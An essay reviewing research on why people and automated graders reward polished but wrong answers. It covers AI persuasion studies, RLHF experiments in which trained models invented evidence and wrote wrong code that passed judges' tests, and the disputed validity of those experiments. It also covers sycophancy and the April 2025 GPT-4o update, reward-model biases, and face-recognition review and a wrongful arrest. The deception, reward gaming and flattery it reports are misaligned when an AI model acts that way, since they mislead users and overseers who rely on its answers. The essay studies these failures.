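A large number of facts can make a case more convincing, as trivial details did for mock jurors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing a political issue with a language model that was trying to change their mind. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

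Of the eight strategies, using facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

The additional claims were often false. With the facts-and-evidence strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is at least nine false claims in an average conversation, compared with about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell when it used the facts-and-evidence strategy, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

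The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims are more likely a by-product of making so many claims at once. Readers apparently couldn't discount them, since the model grew more persuasive as its accuracy fell.

Changing one's mind after hearing 25 relevant facts is reasonable if they are true, but the conversations averaged nine minutes, which would leave a reader about 20 seconds to check each fact. And because the participants rated political opinions, which have no correct answer, the study can't show directly that dense writing makes people accept wrong answers.

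The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own, because a model with a different strategy also argues differently. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to isolating it. It compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In the first study, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the next study, the researchers made some of the AI models reply at roughly the debaters' length and speed.

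Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies and the number of facts in them made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Without the limits, it beat debaters who had practised against it for hours by 4.1 points, and with them the two sides tied. People were randomly assigned to an AI with or without the limits, and the conversations had about the same number of turns, so the difference must come from the limits. The experiment can't separate the effects of the three limits because it applied them all at once.

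After practising, the debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have made them about half a point more persuasive. Their measured persuasiveness rose by one point, which is compatible with the estimate but too small to distinguish from chance, so this is only a weak test of the effect of facts alone.

### Expert graders

Most of these judges were members of the public answering questions on subjects they didn't know. People who know a subject, or who grade for a living, might depend less on polish.

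In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, so they knew which answers were worse and why. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A grader might reasonably prefer a full answer with a small error to one that is too short to be useful. Preferring factual errors to bad grammar is harder to defend, since a grammatical mistake seldom matters as much as a false statement.

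In professional work, polish is harder to separate from substance. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced people from each occupation compared the models' documents with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. According to OpenAI, Claude stood out for appearance, such as slide layout, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Claude's higher score doesn't prove that appearance misled the graders, since clients also want a presentation to look good.

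An overall preference rating can't show what sways judgements of correctness, because it combines everything a grader cares about. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, factual errors lowered crowdworkers' overall ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. Separate scores for accuracy and presentation help only if graders can keep the two apart, and crowdworkers in the same study couldn't entirely do so. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, which was irrelevant but no less factual, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer and let it affect every score. They think precise instructions, several worked examples and trained graders could reduce the problem.

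Surface features may sway academics too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three members of the research team scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass.

When asked about the rights of delayed bus passengers, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better. When asked about a summit in Brussels that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. Oliveira and colleagues think that long answers with many references can create an illusion of validity. Their study had three graders and 23 questions, so it is better at showing what such mistakes look like than how common they are.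 They also changed both the questions and the scoring forms between rounds, so the graders' growing reliance on surface cues could have causes other than fatigue.

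## Does training on approval make models more convincing than correct?

People tend to trust long, confident answers, so a model trained on their ratings might learn to make its wrong answers long and confident too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training two small language models with RLHF and asking people to judge their answers from before and after the training. The study, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, tests the selection argument directly, but the test is disputed.

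### A reading task and a programming task

In the reading task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests. The 10 judges were students with Python experience. They had 10 minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

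Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model with a reward model that had learned from people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and another with a general reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Because judges wrote only two or three simple tests per program, the researchers instead rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests supplied with the problem. This score agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well (a correlation of .59) as the judges agreed with each other (.63).

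In all three cases, training raised approval but barely changed the share of correct answers.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' errors before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' errors after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
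| False approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

False approval rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though these appear as percentages in the study's summary. In both tasks, judges accepted about 60% more wrong answers than before.

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be explained by the model correcting its obvious mistakes. Greater leniency can't fully explain the results either. About half of the reading answers were right, so a judge who approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. With the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

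The judges don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds versus 540).

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Wen and colleagues read the judges' explanations to find out what had convinced them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the gaps in its reasoning were harder to see. For example, it answered a question about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

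The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that could pass all three to five tests a judge came up with, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The judges easily found the error in the untrained model's program because the code was clearly laid out. The trained model used fewer helper functions and more tangled loops, so judges gave up reading its code and relied on their own tests, which the code passed.

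It also made fewer of the errors that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement, but it removes a cue that had helped judges recognise a bad program.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on true correctness, using the right answers and the full sets of tests, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less. This is roughly what we would expect from the selection argument when a reliable check replaces the judge during training. But the reading result is less clear, because this training did nothing to improve the model's explanations, and judges often said they were unsure.

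### Cut passages and a reward model that never saw them

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that faults in the training code may explain much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They had planned to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when models they trained with its code gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

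They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of its length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it rated about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so making the argument more persuasive was almost the only way to raise the score.

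Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2, which can't read such long texts, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

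To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full passages to learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which it had done with the original code, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made some difference.

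They did not repeat the human study or retrain a model with the task-specific reward model, which they expect to have the same problem because it was also trained without the passages. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found milder faults in that experiment. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They doubt that these faults explain most of the programming result.

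The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document, and said they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive the people who judged it. They added that common training software cuts long texts, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies may have to do the same.

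The reply is only partly convincing. Real raters often can't check everything, but the judges in this experiment could look at the passage for three minutes. The reward model therefore had less access to the passage than the people it was meant to imitate. The paper describes its method as a standard form of RLHF and didn't mention this difference. A rater's lack of time also doesn't explain why the model being trained should be given so little of the text.

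### Which findings still hold

The faults in the training don't affect the human measurements. People who were trying to get the answers right did accept more wrong ones from the trained models. But the faults do limit how far the reading result applies to other systems. It shows what can happen when a model can't find the answer and its reward can't detect the failure, which is where harm should be greatest according to the selection argument. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training creates that situation.

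The re-examination has a similar limit. A model's remaining mistakes can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate, and without new human judges the re-examination can't show whether that happened after the repairs. In Wen's own results, approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, so the effect doesn't depend on accuracy falling. The version with the new model and the cut passages could therefore still have misled people.

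The programming result is stronger evidence. Most of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit, and the reward depended on running the program, so the model could earn it by writing better code. The reward was still a weak check of correctness, because a program can pass two easy tests and fail the other 32. The comparison with the full set of tests suggests that developers who test programs more thoroughly should see a smaller effect.

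### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues say that training on approval has already misled people in deployed systems. They attribute this to feedback from users, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators.

The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and withdrew it after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

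Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes the same account's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, approval did harm because of its weight relative to the other rewards. The thumbs ratings were still useful, because a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they, like the training, relied on users' approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that automatic evaluations missed the flattery and that some expert testers said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had responded well, but a trial that measures approval can't reveal that a model is winning it through flattery.

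This is good evidence that the problem can reach a very widely used product, but it doesn't show how much less accurate the answers became. OpenAI published an explanation rather than an experiment, and the company had changed several things at once.

### Why users may reward agreement more than paid raters do

A user who presses thumbs-up is often judging an answer about their own plan, essay or opinion. A paid rater usually has instructions, may have time to check facts, and has less reason to want a flattering answer.

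In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement) when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They reason that someone who asks a question because of a false belief will probably still hold that belief when rating the reply, and will tend to prefer a reply that confirms it. A separate rater is less likely to share the mistake. They did not test this conjecture.

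Whether raters are paid may matter less than whether they wrote the question. The general reward model in Wen's reading task learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts. Paid raters can also share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may all be biased in the same direction, and checking whether they agree with each other won't reveal that.

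### Sycophancy since 2023

Researchers had traced sycophancy to human ratings before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also analysed existing comparisons by human raters and, according to Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities.

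Shapira and colleagues worked out how such a preference gets into a model and grows. Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Arena also uses for its rankings. If, in 60% of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it, the formula gives the agreeing answer a reward higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another,

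odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

where d is the difference in reward and β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the model agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training. With d at 0.41, it would agree 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 94% if β is 10. A preference that 40% of the raters' choices went against has become the model's almost invariable behaviour. The effect is much smaller if the model is already sure of the facts. A model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 7% with β at 5.

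A small preference for agreement in most comparisons doesn't always have this result, because the formula averages the logarithms of the odds. If raters favoured agreement 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten but favoured the correction 95% to 5% in the tenth, corrections would earn the higher reward on average. A few comparisons in which the error is obvious can therefore outweigh a mild general bias toward agreement.

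Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward models had favoured it and less common on the rest.

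Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied a stricter test to five reward models. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when no user had suggested an answer. After a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The four newer models did better overall than the older one, DeBERTa, which favoured the user's suggestion about as often when it was wrong (63%) as when it was right (60%). But one of the newer models, from the Allen Institute for AI, still favoured the wrong suggestion in 58% of cases.

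Sycophancy rates measured in real conversations are lower. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can seldom check advice on these subjects. The figures can't be compared directly with the reward models' rates, because they measure a finished assistant's behavior in ordinary use, where most people aren't insisting on a factual mistake.

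Counting how often a model gives in is also not enough to measure sycophancy, because the user's correction may be right. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore tests whether a model accepts correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones. A model that never changed its answer would do well on a test of resistance alone but be useless to a user who had spotted an error.

### Length, hedging and position in reward models

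Automated evaluators, such as reward models and language models used as judges, score outputs in place of a person. They can process far more text than a human rater, and without fatigue, but several recent tests show that they also respond to surface cues.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor longer answers, using school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem they had a wrong solution, a correct one of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would score correct solutions above wrong ones equally often with or without padding. The DeBERTa reward model did so more often with padding. Without padding it performed at chance, so it was mainly rewarding length.

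Several of the newer reward models were biased towards short answers instead. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. In lens model terms, the developers meant to reduce the utilisation of length as a cue to zero, but they reversed it.

Hedging had a more uniform effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models usually preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

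Moving the correct answer among positions A to D also changed the reward models' accuracy, by 2% to 28%.

### Labels and authority

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to compare pairs of texts with invented labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative pieces. For example, they labeled a text as written by an expert or a language model, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the two labels and left the texts unchanged.

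On the factual questions, the judges preferred texts labelled as an expert's to those labelled simply as human, and preferred those to texts labelled as a language model's. Dates also had large effects. Swapping "1950" and "2025" changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first text by 30 percentage points for factual answers and 16 for creative writing. Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points for creative writing.

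A judge that believed the labels was sometimes reasonable, since it can make sense to prefer a recent answer to a factual question or to trust an expert. This reasoning is weaker for creative writing, because a story doesn't go out of date. If a system passes a claimed author or date to its judge, a dishonest writer could raise their score by changing the label.

The judges also had to explain each verdict, and most of them never mentioned the date. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 did mention it in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, but swapping the dates still changed these two models' choices by more than 30 points. A judge's explanations are therefore a poor guide to which cues it used, as is also true of people. All six models are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

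### Evaluators that favour their own writing

More recent models still respond to style. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. Each candidate's qualifications were the same whichever model wrote the letter, so differences between one candidate's letters came from the writing.

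When evaluators saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below. When evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, Gemini's advantage shrank to 0.12 points, but some evaluators then favored their own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own an extra 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference.

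These gaps are small, but they could decide who gets an interview. Pagan and colleagues imagined that the 25 stronger candidates for a job used one model and the 25 weaker ones used another. In the worst pairing, the choice of model pushed an average of 1.8 stronger candidates out of the top 25. This was in addition to about two who lost their places even when everyone used the same model, because adding a letter changes some rankings.

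The evaluators seem to be responding to the writing itself rather than recognising a particular company's product. Measured features of the writing accounted for almost as much of the variation in scores as the identity of the model that wrote the letter. Evaluators most rewarded close similarity in meaning to the job advertisement, followed by readability. Both might make a letter better, but they are weak evidence about the candidate, because a model can match any advertisement for anyone.

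Fein and colleagues found a related effect in reward models, whose scores rose or fell with how closely an answer matched a particular language model's typical style. The correlations averaged only about .1, but each reward model had correlations of .2 to .4 for some language models. If a developer trains a model against an evaluator that gives higher scores to that model's style, the scores could improve without the answers getting better.

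### Corrections and their costs

Some of these faults are fairly cheap to correct. Fein and colleagues collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in one cue, such as a direct answer and the same answer with a hedge. They average the difference between the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for the two kinds of answer. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, which represents the cue. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every answer before the reward model scores it:

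corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

When α is 1, the correction removes the direction completely. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model or knowing how large the bias is.

Correcting for length largely removed DeBERTa's tendency to score long answers higher. On a broad set of prompts, the correlation between length and reward fell from .61 to .07. When the reward models had to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correction slightly raised the average share of correct choices, from 62.1% to 62.8%. It also made the reward models penalize hedged answers less, without making them favor hedging when they could identify the right answer.

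The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the corrections for length and position each lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, while the correction for hedging left it unchanged. Applying all three together also gave 69.3%.

Correcting more strongly for a cue isn't always better, because the cue can carry useful information as well as bias. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checking whether the reward model favoured high confidence more often when it had identified the right answer. The table gives the correlation between favouring high confidence and identifying the right answer, and a higher correlation is better.

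| Reward model | No correction | Half strength (α = 0.5) | Full strength (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | .18 | .33 | .39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | .27 | .33 | .10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | .35 | .35 | .13 |
| DeBERTa | .00 | .01 | .04 |

Full strength doubled the correlation for the first reward model but removed most of it for the next two, which had responded to confidence in a fairly justified way. Developers would need to test each reward model on questions with known answers before choosing a strength. Such questions are scarcest in the areas where developers most need a good evaluator.

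Better evidence can reduce reliance on style, as the CVs mostly did in Pagan's experiment, but it didn't help every evaluator. When given the CV, DeepSeek V3.2 became considerably more sensitive to which model had written the letter, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most sensitive of the nine evaluators to the least. An employer would therefore have to test an evaluator with the documents it will receive in use.

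The simple correction has not worked for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction that represents agreement with the user, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. The reward models apparently represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other.

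Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested this version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty made the chosen answers less sycophantic. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false and have a detector that recognises even implied agreement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

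## Do machine advice, evidence and criticism improve human review?

Organisations that use AI often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Some of the longest-running research on this practice comes from face recognition, where reviewers' accuracy is easy to measure. The system converts two photographs into lists of numbers and labels them "same person" if the similarity between the lists passes a threshold. A person then looks at the faces and confirms or overrules the result. Because most people are unreliable at matching strangers' faces, the reviewer is often less accurate than the system.

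### How a label shifts the reviewer's verdict

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, analysed the judgements of 343 volunteers on 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite one, so the labels contained no information about the right answer.

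| Label | Pairs of one person judged "same" | Pairs of two people judged "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before people answered "same". They did not detectably change d′, as the small differences in that column are within the margin of error. Distraction should have lowered d′, so this result counts against Fysh and Bindemann's earlier suggestion that labels draw attention away from the faces. The volunteers apparently examined the faces as well as before and then gave some weight to the labels, which were uninformative.

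The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although 18% of volunteers said they didn't trust other people to identify someone and only 8% said this of computers. Asking reviewers whether they trust a source is therefore a poor way to find out how much it influences them.

Labels matter more when the faces are harder to judge. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with a digital mask over the lower part of one face in each pair. The gap in c between the two labels grew from 0.21 to 0.45. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people were as confident as before. In a second study, telling people how often the system was right offset the extra influence. This helped here because the labels were random, but someone who discounts a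 real system's advice also loses many correct answers.

### Why the team does worse than the system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested a more useful adviser. Their 160 participants matched 40 pairs of faces unaided and another 40 with the verdicts of a simulated system. The system was wrong on two of those 40 pairs, and the researchers told participants that it was right 95% of the time.

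With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, but copying all of the system's verdicts would have scored 95%. The reported averages imply that, of the roughly 3.5 mistakes the average participant made with this help, about 0.9 came from accepting the system's errors and 2.6 from overruling its correct verdicts. The average participant also corrected about 1.1 of the system's errors, too few to offset the 2.6 new mistakes.

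The 130 participants who said they trusted the system improved more than the 30 who didn't, but their accuracy also fell more when the system was wrong. On the two pairs that the system got wrong, the trusting group averaged 1.06 right answers, compared with 1.55 on similar pairs they had judged alone. The distrustful group's average fell from 1.57 to 1.33.

Some people did better than the system when they had its help. Fifteen of the 160 got all 40 pairs right, and another 22 made only one mistake. Participants who at least equalled the system had been better than the rest at matching faces without it (85.7% against 79.2%), and people who trusted it more also tended to score higher with its help. Carragher and colleagues suggest that employers could select reviewers who are good at matching faces and trust the system. But those who scored 100% had been no better on their own than those who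 scored 95%, so the difference between many of them was probably luck. Self-confidence was unrelated to accuracy, so it would not help employers choose reviewers.

### Rare impostors and little time

In most experiments, half of the pairs show two different people, but almost everyone at a real border carries their own passport. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger had earlier found that people missed nearly half of the mismatches when mismatches made up 10% of pairs, and a quarter when they made up half.

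In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. Participants judged each pair first without help and then with the output of a real face recognition system, which was right about every pair. One group saw the system's similarity score from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch".

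People who saw scores and people who saw only verdicts improved by about the same amount at telling matches from mismatches, though nobody reached 100%. The verdict group leaned more towards "match", which is the riskier bias at a border. People who saw scores changed their answers less when a score was close to the threshold, while people who saw verdicts changed theirs just as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones.

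The verdicts may not have caused the bias. A third group, which judged the pairs without any system, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group did in its unaided answers. More likely, rare mismatches produced the bias and the scores reduced it. The system made no errors, so the experiment can't show whether scores would also help people catch a system's errors.

Reviewers at a counter also work under time pressure. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer. The advice raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the system's.

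The system helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. They also changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8% after ten seconds. Hua and colleagues expected hurried reviewers to accept more of the system's errors too. Accuracy on pairs the system got wrong fell by 44% of its starting level after two seconds and 31% after ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two system errors in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

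Whether people took the advice depended mainly on how sure they already were. When they had only guessed, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. When they had been definite, they switched on 6.7% of each. These shares include pairs on which they already agreed with the system. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the system is usually right, but it doesn't prevent errors on pairs that are hard for both the person and the system.

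Studies that Hua and colleagues cite found that when a person and a system judge faces independently, combining their answers with a formula can be more accurate than either alone. Participants in these two recent experiments also answered before they saw the system's output, but that wasn't enough. They then had to decide for themselves how much weight to give the advice, and most gave it too little.

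### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

An arrest in 2023 shows how several checks can fail together. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the events in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). On 29 January, a man in Detroit reported that someone had stolen his car at gunpoint shortly after he dropped off a woman he had met that day. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station, where a security camera filmed her.

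On 1 February, the officer in charge asked for a face-recognition search using stills from the video. The image was poor, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one lead, Porcha Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it.

On 3 February, the victim looked at six photographs, including an eight-year-old police photograph of Woodruff. He picked her, explaining that he had spent several hours with the woman. The officer, who was present, asked whether he was sure, and he said yes. A police captain approved the request for an arrest warrant, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it.

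Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February. The officer who saw her realised at once that they had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Woodruff also had a large tattoo that didn't fit the description. She spent the day in detention, where she had contractions, and went to hospital after her release that evening. The court dismissed the charges on 7 March.

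By then, seven people besides the officer had endorsed the identification or the warrant. This could have happened without carelessness, since each had reason to think someone else had already established who the woman was.

### Why the lineup was not a second check

A facial recognition search looks for people who resemble the person in the picture. ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, explains that if that person isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, but the top candidates may still be the closest lookalikes among several million photographs. The police put one of them in a lineup with five people an officer has picked by hand, and those five will usually look less like the offender. A witness who chooses the best likeness will therefore tend to choose the innocent lookalike.

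The witness and the algorithm therefore make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time when the offender is in the lineup. They pick an innocent suspect 6% of the time if the police found that person through something unrelated to appearance, such as a car's registration, but 40% of the time if the suspect is a lookalike. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 10 (60/6) for a suspect found without relying on appearance, but only by 1.5 (60/40) for a lookalike.

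| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After the witness picks an ordinary suspect | After the witness picks a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 60% |
| 10% | 53% | 14% |

The percentages are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A prosecutor who treats the pick as ordinary eyewitness evidence will overestimate the chance of guilt, even if the witness is honest and the lineup otherwise follows the rules.

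Independent evidence has to come from something other than the face, and some already existed in this case. The victim knew the woman as "Trinidad". The day before the lineup, a man whom police had caught driving the stolen car gave the same name for the woman in the picture and said she was a Facebook friend. Checking for an alibi or visiting Woodruff's home would also have tested the lead independently of her resemblance to the woman.

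According to the ACLU, all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests from face recognition followed this pattern of a false match and then a mistaken witness. The city's police chief acknowledged that going straight from a face recognition search to a lineup can taint the lineup. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), from another of the three cases, changed the police department's rules. Officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a search and a lineup, and they need independent evidence against someone before putting that person in a lineup. The settlement also required the police to audit earlier arrests that followed a search.

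Woodruff lost her lawsuit against the officer in August 2025, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that her lawyer planned to appeal. The judge called the arrest troubling but did not decide whether the search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's side had not adopted that argument.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The Detroit case shows why courts will also have to decide what counts as corroboration. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Nobody knows the true number, partly because police often don't tell defendants that they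 used it.

### Article 14 and the two-person rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output when needed. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

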